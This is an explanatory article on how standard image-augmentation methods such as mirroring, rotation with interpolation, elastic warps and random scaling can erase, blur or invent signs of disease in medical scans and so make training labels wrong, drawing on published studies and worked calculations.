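# How standard data augmentation can erase or invent disease in medical images

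## What augmentation assumes, and why medical images strain the assumption

Data augmentation means training an image model on altered copies of its images. A program rotates, mirrors, warps, darkens or crops each picture and gives the copy the same label as the original. The practice developed with everyday photographs, where a mirrored cat is still a cat. Developers of medical models have adopted it widely because labelled scans are scarce. On a scan, though, the sign of disease may be small, faint or dependent on position. An alteration that would be harmless in an everyday photograph can remove that sign, change its meaning or create a false one, which makes the copy's label wrong.

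### Learning from labelled scans

Most current image models are neural networks, functions that turn pixel values into a prediction using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training requires images already labeled with the correct answer. For each image, the training program compares the network's prediction with the label, computes a single number called the loss that measures the mismatch, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program goes through the whole collection many times.

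Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*, trained such a network on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Each label recorded only whether the breast contained a benign lesion and whether it contained a malignant one. (A lesion is a region of abnormal tissue, such as a tumour or cyst.) The labels gave no location, so the network had to learn to find the relevant spots among more than five million pixels per image.

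This task is classification: one answer, or a few, for the whole image. In segmentation, the model marks pixel by pixel which part of the image belongs to an organ or lesion, and the label is a mask, usually an outline that an expert has drawn. Researchers commonly grade segmentation with the Dice score. If P is the set of pixels that the model marked and E the set that the expert marked, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap E|}{|P| + |E|}$$

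which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect agreement). The score is harsh on small targets, as *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) points out. A model that misses five pixels of a 1,000-pixel organ still scores above 0.99. Missing five pixels of a ten-pixel lesion brings the score down to 0.67.

The usual measure for classification is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shen and colleagues reached 0.93 for malignant findings. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains that AUROC depends only on how the model ranks images. A model that gives every patient too high a score can therefore still have a perfect AUROC.

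Both measures can hide the errors that matter most to a patient. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) show a case where a model finds nearly all diseased pixels but misses whole lesions, which can happen when one large lesion contains most of those pixels.

### Small datasets and the appeal of extra copies

A network with millions of weights and only a few hundred training scans can reach a low training loss by memorizing details of individual images. It then does well on those scans and badly on new patients, which is called overfitting. Small medical datasets make this more likely. Expert annotation is slow and expensive, and privacy rules restrict sharing, as *SULBA* notes. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, holds roughly a million images. *Data Augmentation for medical imaging* (Garcea, Serra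 and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 362 studies, and more than half of those that compared results with and without augmentation used fewer than 1,000 samples.

Augmentation makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images. If the network trains on the same scan at many slightly different angles, the exact position of a pixel stops predicting the label, and training favours features that persist under rotation. The network becomes less sensitive to differences that should not affect the answer. But copies of one patient's scan add no new patients. Garcea and colleagues observe that such copies correlate strongly with each other and cannot help a model generalise beyond the population in the original data.

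The standard alterations came from photography. AlexNet, an early and influential photograph classifier, trained on random crops, horizontal reflections and shifted colours, according to *Knowledge-Guided Data-Centric AI in Healthcare* (2022). Garcea and colleagues found affine transformations (flips, rotations, shifts, scaling, cropping and shearing) in 64% of the medical studies they reviewed. They write that many researchers use whatever the standard deep-learning libraries offer, though those libraries do not fully support medical images.

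Standard augmentation often helps with medical images. Across the studies that allowed a comparison, Garcea and colleagues found a median relative improvement of around 10%. They urge caution with that figure because it pools very different experiments and because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Even so, such an improvement would be unlikely if standard augmentation usually made medical labels wrong. Any damage depends on the particular alteration and task.

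### The augmented loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over *m* labelled images. Augmented training minimises

$$L_{\text{aug}}(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\,\ell\big(f_w(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\right]$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The program draws the transformation $t$ at random from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ chosen by the developer, for instance rotations of up to ten degrees either way. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) analyses augmentation in this form. In practice the program cannot compute the full average, so it samples a limited number of transformations per image.

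In this formula $t$ acts on the image and leaves the label alone. Minimising it makes sense only if $y_i$ is a correct label for $t(x_i)$ as well as for $x_i$. Writing $y(x)$ for the true answer to image $x$, the requirement is

$$y(t(x)) = y(x)$$

for every image and every transformation that the program might draw. A transformation that meets it is label-preserving. In *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017), the researchers call this assumption unrealistic and report that many augmentation strategies in actual use violate it.

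The assumption can fail even for photographs and simple drawings. Bouyahia and colleagues mention the handwritten digits 6 and 9, which a half-turn makes hard to tell apart, and objects that a large shift pushes out of the frame. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) also points out that a small shift is safe while a large one is not. Whether translation preserves the label therefore depends on its range.

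Whether an augmented image still fits its label depends as much on the task as on the strength of the augmentation. Mirroring a chest scan with a tumour in the left lung makes the tumour appear on the right. The label "tumour present" still fits the mirrored copy, but "tumour in the left lung" is now wrong.

The rule is different again for segmentation, because the label is itself an image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on blood-smear microscopy, applies each geometric change to both the image and its mask, but each brightness or colour change to the image only. This gives segmentation some protection that classification lacks. A crop that removes a lesion from the image also removes it from the mask, so the two agree, whereas a whole-image label would still be positive for disease. Brightness and colour changes can make the image and mask disagree, because the mask will still outline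 a faint lesion that darkening has hidden.

Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, conclude from such cases that "augmentation policy forms part of the clinical task definition". Their example is rotation, which is harmless for a magnified photograph of a mole but may make a chest X-ray of a standing patient implausible. On this view, a developer must decide what the model will diagnose, and from which kind of image, before choosing the transformations. This standard seems right, and it is stricter than using a library's defaults.

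### How scans differ from photographs

The most obvious difference is that the part of the image that decides the label can be much smaller in medical images. The relevant object fills at least 1% of the image in ImageNet, while cancer cells can fill as little as a hundred-millionth of a microscope slide image of tissue, according to Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues in *Needles in Haystacks* (2019). Other lesions are larger, such as a mass in a mammogram, which covers around 2% of the image according to *A Two-Stage Multiple Instance Learning Framework for the Detection of Breast Cancer* (2020).

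Pawlowski and colleagues also tested how object size affects training. They placed a single handwritten 3 among other digits on increasingly large canvases and trained networks to detect whether it was present. With about 11,000 training images, the networks did reasonably well as long as the 3 filled more than 0.3% of the canvas. On crops from tissue slides, which had far fewer distinct lesions, the limit was about 1%. Below these sizes accuracy fell, sometimes to the level of guessing, and the number of images needed for good results rose steeply as the object shrank. Developers therefore want more training copies when lesions are small, but a crop can also miss small lesions most easily.

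Context can matter on a scan in a way it seldom does in a photograph. Shen and colleagues give the example of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium in the breast. They are common in both benign and malignant findings, but specks that follow a milk duct strongly suggest cancer. An alteration could leave every speck visible and still disturb this arrangement.

A photograph's brightness depends on the lighting and the camera, and viewers ignore most of the variation, but pixel values in a medical image may be measurements. In computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays, each value on the Hounsfield scale records how strongly the tissue at that point absorbs the rays. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2025), a study of CT models, keeps its brightness changes within a narrow range for this reason. It also turns off flips along the head-to-foot axis to maintain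 diagnostic orientation. Orientation carries information because radiographers take many scans in standard views, whereas photographs can be taken from any position.

A diagnosis can depend on colour and texture, whereas a car is still a car whatever its colour. Dermatologists use pigment to help judge a mole, and *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns that excessive colour changes may alter how the lesion appears. Pathologists stain tissue before they look at it, and the resulting colours can carry diagnostic information. *TAP-Path* (2026), a study of tissue slides, therefore allows flips, quarter-turns and mild changes of brightness and contrast, but avoids aggressive recolouring. Chest X-rays require nearly the opposite caution, because there the suspect step is turning the image.

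A transformation that passes the label test is not necessarily useful. Rotation is safe for tissue slides because tissue has no natural "up", but *Advancing Histopathology with Deep Learning Under Data Scarcity* (2024) argues that new orientations add variety to photographs but not to slides. Augmentation can also reduce accuracy on photographs, so its assumption is not entirely secure even there. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared ImageNet networks trained with and without random cropping and resizing. Cropping lowered accuracy for about 12% of the classes, including a 22-point drop for "cassette player", and the paper found no pattern in which classes suffered.

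### Erasure, fabrication and mere strangeness

Warnings about "unrealistic" augmentation tend to run together three outcomes with different consequences.

Lesion erasure occurs when an alteration removes or hides the sign of disease but the image is still labelled as diseased. Conventional transformations have no safeguard against this, because the program applies them without regard to the label or the anatomy, as *MedDiffuseMix* (2026) notes. Suppose half of the training scans contain a tumour, and augmentation hides it in a fifth of their copies. The copies with no visible tumour then consist of the healthy scans, 0.5 of the training set, and the erased ones, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, a model that minimises the usual loss will give a tumour-free image a 0.1/0.6, or 17%, chance of tumour, when the correct value is zero.

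In a case this simple, AUROC would not reveal the problem, because scans with a visible tumour would still rank above all the others. In real training, the network can lower its loss further by using any other feature that separates the erased scans from the healthy ones. Aziz and colleagues list scanner signatures, annotations and cropping conventions among the features that networks can exploit.

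Lesion fabrication, the opposite error, occurs when an alteration creates a sign of disease, or a disease label, that the patient's scan does not support. If a distortion puts a tumour-like mark on a fifth of the healthy copies and they keep the label "healthy", the same arithmetic lowers the best score for a genuine tumour from 100% to 83%. False marks under a healthy label therefore make the model more likely to miss disease, while erased lesions make false alarms more likely. In *A Critical Appraisal of Data Augmentation Methods for Imaging-Based Medical Diagnosis Applications*, Pattilachan, Demir and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that poorly chosen augmentation distorts or covers parts of medical images, and they expected it to cause both kinds of error.

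An augmented image can also look unrealistic and still match its label. For example, warping may give a liver a shape that no patient has but leave its tumour visible. Garcea and colleagues note that unconstrained warping can produce highly unrealistic images, and that researchers still debate whether this affects results. They add that training on blends of two images has improved networks' performance on new data, even though the blends may mean nothing to a human viewer. A plausible explanation is that a correctly labelled but unrealistic image trains the network to give the right answer on an input that no scanner will produce, which doesn't contradict the real scans.

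*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) makes a stricter assumption, that transformed data follow approximately the same distribution as the originals. This rules out anatomically impossible livers as well as wrong labels. Bouyahia and colleagues drop that assumption and derive an upper limit on the gap between a model's loss on new, unaltered data and its loss on the augmented training set. One term of the limit grows with $D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{aug}})$, a standard measure of how far the augmented data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{aug}}$, depart from the real data, $\mathcal{D}$. Another term shrinks as the model depends less on individual training images, which stronger augmentation encourages. They conclude that moderate augmentation works best, and illustrate the theory on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

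The term for departure from real data does not distinguish bizarre scans with correct labels from lifelike scans with false ones. Suppose a share ε of the copies are image-label pairs that could never occur in reality, while the rest follow the real distribution. The divergence is then −ln(1 − ε), whichever kind those copies are. This distinction matters most on a scan because only the lifelike scans with false labels train the network towards a wrong answer on images that it will meet in a hospital.

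## Flips, rotation and elastic deformation

### Mirroring and the two sides of the body

Geometric augmentation moves the pixels of an image by flipping, rotating, shifting, stretching or warping it. The simplest case is a left-right flip, which makes a chest X-ray show the heart on the wrong side of the chest. A few people do have this anatomy. In dextrocardia the heart lies on the right, and in situs inversus all the organs of the chest and abdomen are mirrored. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, shows a case in which the aortic arch, the heart and the air bubble in the stomach are all on the right, and notes in the caption that the image "has been labeled correctly and is not flipped".

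A flipped chest X-ray can look like one from a patient with dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart is on the right side of the chest. Radiopaedia's *Spurious dextrocardia* describes a man who had a chest X-ray because of a cough. Someone saved the film back to front and then put the orientation marker on the wrong side, so the marker matched the image and his heart appeared to be on the right. Only his earlier images revealed the mistake. A network that receives one image at a time can't make that comparison.

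Suppose a developer wants to detect situs inversus and a share *p* of the training films show it. The augmentation program mirrors each film with probability one half. Films with the heart on the left now have two origins: normal films that the program left alone, which make up (1 − *p*)/2 of the total, and films of situs inversus that it flipped, which make up *p*/2. The share labelled as diseased among them is

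$$\frac{p/2}{(1-p)/2 + p/2} = p$$

and the same calculation gives *p* for films with the heart on the right. The position of the heart therefore carries no information about the label. If nothing else separates the two groups, AUROC falls to 0.5. Each flipped film of situs inversus is a case of lesion erasure in the broad sense, and each flipped normal film is a fabrication.

Most chest labels do not name a side, so they stay correct after a flip. In *Data Augmentation for Brain-Tumor Segmentation*, Nalepa, Marcinkiewicz and Kawulok (2019) argue for mirroring brain scans. The brain is roughly symmetrical, so swapping the hemispheres produces a plausible scan. If the tumours in a small training set happen to lie mostly in one hemisphere, mirrored copies stop the network from learning that tumours belong there.

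Radiologists consulted by Elgendi, Nasir and colleagues (2021) for *The Effectiveness of Image Augmentation in Deep Learning Networks for Detecting COVID-19* advised against left-right flips of chest X-rays because a heart in the right half of the chest is not normal physiology and might confuse training. Their objection is about realism, since the label "COVID-19" still fits the mirrored film. Flipping makes right-sided hearts common in the training data, which may or may not affect the diagnosis of COVID-19. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) reports that flips helped networks grade image quality but not outline regions of the heart, even on the same cardiac ultrasound images.

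Mirroring is a more definite problem for segmentation tools whose labels name a side. Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022), in *TotalSegmentator*, trained a model to outline 104 structures on CT scans, 61 of which, including 24 ribs, have "left" or "right" in their names. They used nnU-Net, a popular framework that configures a segmentation network to suit the dataset and includes mirroring in its default augmentation. They removed the mirroring because with it the model could not properly tell left structures from right ones. They give no scores for the version trained with mirroring, so the size of the effect is unknown.

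Flipping the mask along with the image does not solve this problem. The outline of the right kidney still fits the kidney's edge, but it now marks an organ on the patient's left as "right kidney". A developer can correct the names by swapping the left and right labels after each flip. That works for kidneys and ribs, but the liver still ends up on the wrong side of the body.

In a mirrored abdomen, the kidney labelled "right" still lies on the same side as the liver, so a network could in principle learn to tell the kidneys apart by the organs near them. This is harder with the hip bones, because the pelvis is nearly symmetrical and the liver may be outside the image. *GUMP-Net* (2026), a study of pelvic segmentation, leaves out horizontal flips for this reason. A mirrored left ankle looks much like a right one, and the study does flip ankle scans to balance the numbers of left and right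 legs.

In *Output of anatomical model*, a post on the forum of the medical-imaging competition site Grand Challenge, shirshak.acharya (2024) described what looks like the hip problem in practice. After about 140 passes through the data, an nnU-Net model outlined the sacrum correctly but labelled both hip bones as left. The post gives no cause, but either default mirroring or an error in preparing the labels would explain it.

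Developers have trained kidney segmentation models both with and without mirroring. *Role of Image Acquisition and Patient Phenotype Variations in Automatic Segmentation* (2023) used a version of nnU-Net without mirroring to separate left and right kidneys. *Multi-Scale Supervised 3D U-Net for Kidneys and Kidney Tumor Segmentation* (2020) kept mirroring for a model that had to find kidneys and tumours. The two choices are compatible because a tumour mask that does not specify left or right stays correct after a flip. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2022) similarly say in *Fully Convolutional Network for the Semantic Segmentation of Medical Images* that flipping may confuse a model that has to detect left and right.

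### Rotation and the loss of fine detail

A flip or a quarter turn of a square image moves every pixel exactly onto a position in the original grid. At most other angles, the grids don't line up. For each pixel of the rotated image, the program finds the corresponding point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program estimates its value from the surrounding pixels, a step called interpolation.

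Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel. Bilinear interpolation, a common choice for images, takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the point. If the point lies a fraction *a* of the way from one column to the next and a fraction *b* of the way from one row to the next, the new value is

$$(1-a)(1-b)\,I_{00} + a(1-b)\,I_{10} + (1-a)b\,I_{01} + ab\,I_{11}$$

where the four *I* values are the surrounding pixels. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, work through an example. The upper neighbours have values 3 and 7, the lower ones 5 and 9, and the point lies three quarters of the way across and halfway down. Interpolating across gives 6 for the upper pair and 8 for the lower pair, and averaging those two gives 7.

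This averaging hardly matters in smooth tissue, but it can weaken a tiny bright spot. Take a microcalcification, one of the calcium specks in a mammogram, and suppose that it fills a single pixel and is 100 units brighter than its surroundings. Shift the image by half a pixel to the right and half a pixel down. Each of the four pixels that now share the speck receives a quarter of its brightness:

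| Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|
| one pixel of 100 | four pixels of 25 |

The total is still 100, but the peak has lost three quarters of its contrast. For a general offset of *dx* and *dy* from the nearest pixel centre, each at most half a pixel, the share that the brightest pixel keeps is

$$(1-|dx|)(1-|dy|)$$

If the offsets are random, each factor averages ¾, so the speck keeps 9/16 of its peak on average, or about 56%. The loss varies across a rotated image because the offset depends on position. A speck at the exact centre keeps its full peak, but rotating the image by one degree moves a pixel 100 columns from the centre by about 1.75 rows, which leaves a speck there with 73% of its peak.

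Interpolation also smooths the noise, which offsets part of the loss. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging four pixels halves the noise. In the half-pixel example, the peak falls to a quarter and the noise to a half, so the speck stands out half as much. An obvious speck will probably stay visible, but a barely visible one may disappear into the background while its label stays positive.

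Larger spots are much less affected. A uniform spot at least two pixels wide and two pixels high always keeps at least one pixel at full contrast after a shift, and only its rim softens. Specks are more likely to fade if the developer has shrunk the mammogram to fit the network, because more of them then cover only a single pixel. They also fade more when the program rotates, scales and shifts an image in separate steps and interpolates each time. Three successive half-pixel shifts in both directions leave a single-pixel speck with 14% of its original peak. The program can avoid this build-up by combining all the movements into one map of coordinates and interpolating once. Deliberate Gaussian blur, a separate augmentation, spreads a speck in a similar way. The same loss occurs when developers rotate a patient's scan at prediction time to average several answers.

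Masks need different treatment from scans because their values are category labels. If 1 stands for liver, 2 for kidney and 3 for spleen, averaging a liver pixel with a spleen pixel would produce a kidney pixel. *Kidney abnormality segmentation in thorax-abdomen CT scans* (2023) therefore used cubic interpolation, which fits third-degree polynomials to the surrounding values, for the scans and nearest-neighbour interpolation for the masks. This mismatch is harmless for an organ, but rotating a one-pixel lesion can leave a faint smudge in the image and no lesion in the mask.

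Rotation also creates empty corners, which programs often fill with zeros, as Nalepa and colleagues describe. On an X-ray, zero is usually black. On a raw CT scan, zero is the Hounsfield value of water, so if the default is left unchanged, the corners appear to contain water instead of air.

The safe range of rotation depends on how staff take the image. Elgendi's radiologists accepted tilts of up to about five degrees on a chest X-ray because such tilts occur in clinical practice, but they advised against turns of up to 90 degrees. The kidney study also limited rotation of its CT scans to five degrees. These limits concern whether the image looks realistic. A lung opacity is still an opacity after a 90-degree turn, and interpolation blur does not simply increase with the angle, since a quarter turn causes none.

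### Elastic deformation and its origin in handwriting

Rotation and scaling apply the same transformation to the whole image, while elastic deformation moves different parts in different directions, like pulling on a picture printed on a rubber sheet. Simard and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced their version in 2003 to train networks that read handwritten digits.

1. For every pixel, draw two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical.
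2. Smooth each of the two resulting fields with a Gaussian filter of width σ, so that neighbouring pixels move in similar directions.
3. Multiply the smoothed fields by a factor α, which sets how far the pixels move.
4. Look up each new pixel at its displaced position in the original image, using bilinear interpolation.

Writing *r* for the random field, $G_\sigma$ for the Gaussian filter and * for smoothing, the displacement *u* and the warped image *x′* at position *p* are

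$$u = \alpha\,(G_\sigma * r), \qquad x'(p) = x\big(p + u(p)\big)$$

The width σ determines how the image warps. When σ is very small, neighbouring pixels move independently and the image breaks up. At intermediate values the image bends, and at very large values all pixels move together, so the warp becomes a plain shift. The best setting for digits on a grid of 29 by 29 pixels was σ = 4 and α = 34.

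Simard and colleagues had a physical reason for this. They assumed that the muscles of the hand oscillate involuntarily and that inertia damps the oscillations, so smooth random warps imitate how one person's 7 differs from another's. Their results on MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing, supported the idea. A convolutional network had a test error of 0.6% with affine distortions, such as shifts and rotations, and 0.4% with elastic ones. A simpler network's error fell from 1.6% without distortions to 1.1% with affine ones and 0.7% with elastic ones.

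Elastic deformation became a standard tool in medical imaging with *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), which introduced a segmentation network trained on microscope images of cells and nerve tissue. Training relied on strong augmentation to make up for the small number of annotated images, and the network outperformed the best earlier method in a contest on outlining neuronal structures. The analogy with handwriting is reasonable because soft tissue bends. But disease also changes the shape of organs, and a random deformation field does not distinguish those changes from normal bending.

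The settings used for digits do not carry over to CT either. A width of σ = 4 pixels is about a seventh of a 29-pixel image, equivalent to about 70 pixels in a 512-pixel CT slice. At 0.7 mm per pixel, a 5.5 mm lung nodule is roughly eight pixels across. A warp with σ = 70 moves the nodule almost as a unit, perhaps stretching it slightly. With the original σ = 4, the displacement varies across the nodule, which dents and ripples its margin.

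A nodule's margin can determine the diagnosis. *Lung RADS 2022*, the American College of Radiology's scheme for lung cancer screening, classifies a solid nodule next to the lung's lining as benign if it is under 10 mm with a smooth margin and an oval, lens-like or triangular shape. Spiculation, fine spikes radiating from the edge, raises suspicion of cancer. A rippled copy of a smooth nodule that keeps the label "benign" is therefore lesion fabrication. Interpolation can also blur the spikes of a malignant nodule, erasing part of the evidence of cancer.

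### Local stretching and folding

Researchers measure how much a warp stretches tissue with the Jacobian determinant. Let φ(*p*) = *p* + *u*(*p*) be the point in the original image that supplies pixel *p* of the warped one. In two dimensions, with horizontal and vertical displacements $u_x$ and $u_y$, the determinant is

$$|J| = \left(1+\frac{\partial u_x}{\partial x}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial u_y}{\partial y}\right) - \frac{\partial u_x}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial u_y}{\partial x}$$

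The Jacobian determinant of φ gives the local change in area, or in volume for 3D images. A value of 1 means no change. Because φ maps the new image back to the old one, a value of 1.25 means that a patch of the new image holds tissue from a patch 1.25 times as large, so the tissue there shrinks to 80% of its original area. If the determinant is constant across a lesion, it gives the lesion's change in size directly.

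A determinant of zero or less means that the warp folds the image over itself. *FractMorph* (Kebriti, 2025) explains this for image registration, the task of aligning one scan with another. In one dimension, folding happens when the displacement drops by a pixel or more from one pixel to the next, so that neighbours land on the same spot or swap places. A strong warp with too little smoothing (a large α with a small σ) makes folds likely. Inside a fold, the same strip of tissue can appear more than once, with one copy reversed. A single nodule could then appear as two or three, which would make a lesion count wrong.

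A developer might check for folds by computing the determinant at every pixel, but the usual method can miss them. It estimates each derivative by central differences, which compare the neighbours on either side of a pixel and ignore the pixel itself. Suppose a warp sends four consecutive pixels to positions 0.6, 0.4, 2.6 and 2.4, so that the first two swap places and so do the last two. The central difference at the second pixel is (2.6 − 0.6)/2 = 1, the same value as with no distortion.

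*On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration* (2022) defines folding more strictly, using small triangles between neighbouring pixels. A warp folds a triangle if it reverses the triangle's orientation, as turning over a paper triangle would. *A survey on deep learning in medical image registration* (2023) reports that a two-dimensional warp is free of folds only if four different finite-difference estimates are positive, and that a three-dimensional warp needs ten. *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (2026) shows a warp that folds between grid points even though the usual determinant is at least 0.25 at every grid point.

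It is simpler to generate warps that cannot fold. A diffeomorphic warp is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so every point of tissue appears exactly once. A program builds one by generating a smooth velocity field and moving each point along it in many small steps. Nalepa and colleagues used diffeomorphic warps to make new images of brain tumours and found that this significantly improved their networks, especially in combination with affine transformations. These warps are guaranteed to preserve only topology, so they can still double the size of a tumour or give it a wavy edge.

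Elastic deformation can also fail to reproduce how parts of the body change together. When brain tissue wastes away, the fluid-filled spaces around it grow, but an ordinary random warp changes each region independently. In *Fast Anatomy-Aware Diffeomorphic Augmentation for Brain MRI*, Hossain, Roberts and colleagues (2026) built a generator called BrainAug that links each region to its neighbours and to its counterpart in the other hemisphere, then adjusts the fluid to compensate for changes in tissue volume. They compared the correlations between regional volumes in the generated brains with those in real people. The two sets agreed closely for BrainAug (r = 0.854) and hardly at all for random warps (r between −0.09 and 0.09).

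To see whether this mattered for segmentation, Hossain and colleagues trained networks on variants of a single brain template and tested them on seven other datasets. BrainAug raised the average Dice score by 5.4 percentage points over the better random method with one template, and by 2.7 and 1.6 points with two others. Adding random warps to BrainAug made no significant difference on one dataset and lowered Dice by 1.3 to 1.9 points on two more. The masks moved with the images, so wrong labels cannot explain the drop. Unrealistic anatomy may be the cause, but the combined version applied three warps in succession, so the amount of distortion could also be responsible. A single template is an extreme case, and the researchers expect smaller gains with larger and more varied training sets.

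Other evidence on unrealistic warps is mixed. Nalepa and colleagues cite one study in which aggressive elastic deformation may have worsened the segmentation of brain tumours, and another in which visibly unrealistic images improved the segmentation of heart scans.

### Labels that depend on size or shape

In segmentation, the network learns where an object's edge is, and elastic deformation warps the mask along with the image. If the warp enlarges a nodule, it enlarges the outline by the same amount, so the label still fits the image apart from small interpolation errors. *Beyond Accuracy* includes elastic deformation of blood cells for this reason.

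The label is not adjusted in this way when it is a single word derived from size. If a screening CT shows a solid lung nodule with a mean diameter of 5.5 mm, enlarging the scan by 15% increases the diameter to 6.3 mm. Because volume grows with the cube of the diameter, the nodule's volume increases by about 52%, from 87 to 132 mm³ if it is a sphere.

Under Lung-RADS, a solid nodule below 6 mm (113 mm³) at the first scan is category 2, benign, and the next screening scan is due after 12 months. From 6 mm to just under 8 mm, it is category 3, probably benign, and the next scan is due after six months. The enlarged copy therefore needs a different label from the original. *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025) confirms that the 2022 version, then still the latest, left the size thresholds unchanged. A 6 mm threshold also applies to nodules that doctors find by chance outside screening. 2 Minute Medicine's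 *Fleischner Society Guidelines 2017 Update* reports that low-risk adults generally need no follow-up for nodules below that size but do for larger ones.

A 5.5 mm nodule crosses the 6 mm threshold when it is enlarged by just over 9%. If the program draws scale factors evenly between 0.85 and 1.15, a range that Elgendi and colleagues took from a published recipe, about a fifth of the nodule's copies will be in the wrong category. A narrower range reduces the number of wrong labels near a threshold but cannot remove them all. The range of 0.95 to 1.05 in the kidney CT study would leave this nodule in its original category but would still mislabel some copies of nodules between about 5.7 and 6.3 mm.

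This argument assumes that the network can infer real size from pixels. It can if the developer has resampled every scan to the same spacing, as Wasserthal and colleagues did with their CT scans, at 1.5 mm in every direction. Random scaling then breaks a reliable link between pixels and millimetres. If the scans have different magnifications and the network receives no information about spacing, that link is already unreliable. On a chest X-ray, magnification also depends on the distances between the X-ray tube, the patient and the detector, so modest random scaling imitates real variation.

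The effect is weaker when the label comes from a biopsy. An enlarged picture of a cancer still shows a cancer, so the label stays correct, unlike a size category. But randomly enlarging and shrinking images weakens the statistical connection between size and malignancy, which makes size a less useful clue for the network.

A label can depend entirely on shape. *Biological Sex Determination in Cadavers Using Deep Learning Algorithms* (2026) used CT images of the pelvis and skull from 141 bodies, 103 male and 38 female. Augmentation is attractive for such a small, unbalanced dataset, but the researchers excluded grid-based warps from their custom augmentation so that the model would learn from realistic anatomy. A warp that narrowed a female pelvis could make it look more male while the label stayed female. Nalepa and colleagues note that researchers rarely use shear on medical images because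 they usually want to preserve the original shapes.

The same concern applies to brain atrophy. BrainAug can shrink the hippocampus (a structure important for memory) and enlarge the fluid spaces, as happens in Alzheimer's disease. This is useful for segmentation, because the outlines change with the image. But if the same warp were used to train a classifier to separate healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's, it could give a healthy person's scan a convincing sign of disease while the label stayed "healthy". A more realistic warp would make the wrong label more harmful. Hossain and colleagues tested their method on segmentation and registration, where this conflict does not arise.

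Comparing the area of each mask before and after transformation can catch some of these errors. *Identifying Surgical Instruments in Laparoscopy Using Deep Learning Instance Segmentation* (2025) used this check when training a model to recognise surgical instruments, and kept only transformations that changed the area slightly. Applied to lesions, the same rule would reject copies in which a nodule had grown by half or moved out of the frame, but it would miss a smooth nodule becoming jagged if its area stayed the same. The check also requires an outline of the lesion, which many classification datasets lack.

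### The COVID-19 X-ray experiments of 2021

During the first year of the pandemic, many groups trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often with geometric augmentation. Elgendi and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed gave no reason for using it or leaving it out. They compared each of four published augmentation recipes against no augmentation, using 17 networks already trained on photographs.

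The three datasets contained 100, 374 and 474 images. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation: they divided each dataset into ten parts and let each part in turn serve as validation data for a network trained on the other nine. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and *FP* and *FN* the numbers of false ones. The coefficient is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. Averaged over the 17 networks, the scores were as follows.

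| Augmentation | 100 images | 374 images | 474 images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Recipe 1: rotation up to 15°, flips, scaling, shear, shifts | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Recipe 2: rotation up to 90°, shear, shifts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Recipe 3: rotation up to 30°, flips | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Recipe 4: rotation up to 10°, flips, shifts | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

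The networks trained without augmentation came first on every dataset. The recipe with rotations of up to 90 degrees was the worst on average, and its validation accuracy was significantly below that of the unaugmented networks on all three datasets (p = 0.002, 0.015 and 0.001). According to *Preliminary Stages for COVID-19 Detection Using Image Processing*, this recipe came from work on CT slices, so its poor performance on X-rays is less surprising. The recipe with the smallest rotations did not differ significantly in accuracy from no augmentation (p = 0.11, 0.06 and 0.07).

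The consistent ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the third dataset combines the first two. On the 374 images from Louisiana, every method did poorly, and the gaps of 0.03 to 0.05 were about as large as the standard deviations. Training lasted only eight passes through the data, and the augmented networks may have needed more because augmentation makes the training images harder to fit. The altered copies also replaced the originals, whereas a developer with 100 images might prefer to keep the originals and add the copies.

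The paper describes the flips as horizontal, but its printed code turns on RandYReflection, a MATLAB option that flips images top to bottom. If the experiments used this code, three of the four recipes trained networks partly on upside-down chest images, which the paper's radiologists advised against. The results would then provide little evidence about left-right mirroring.

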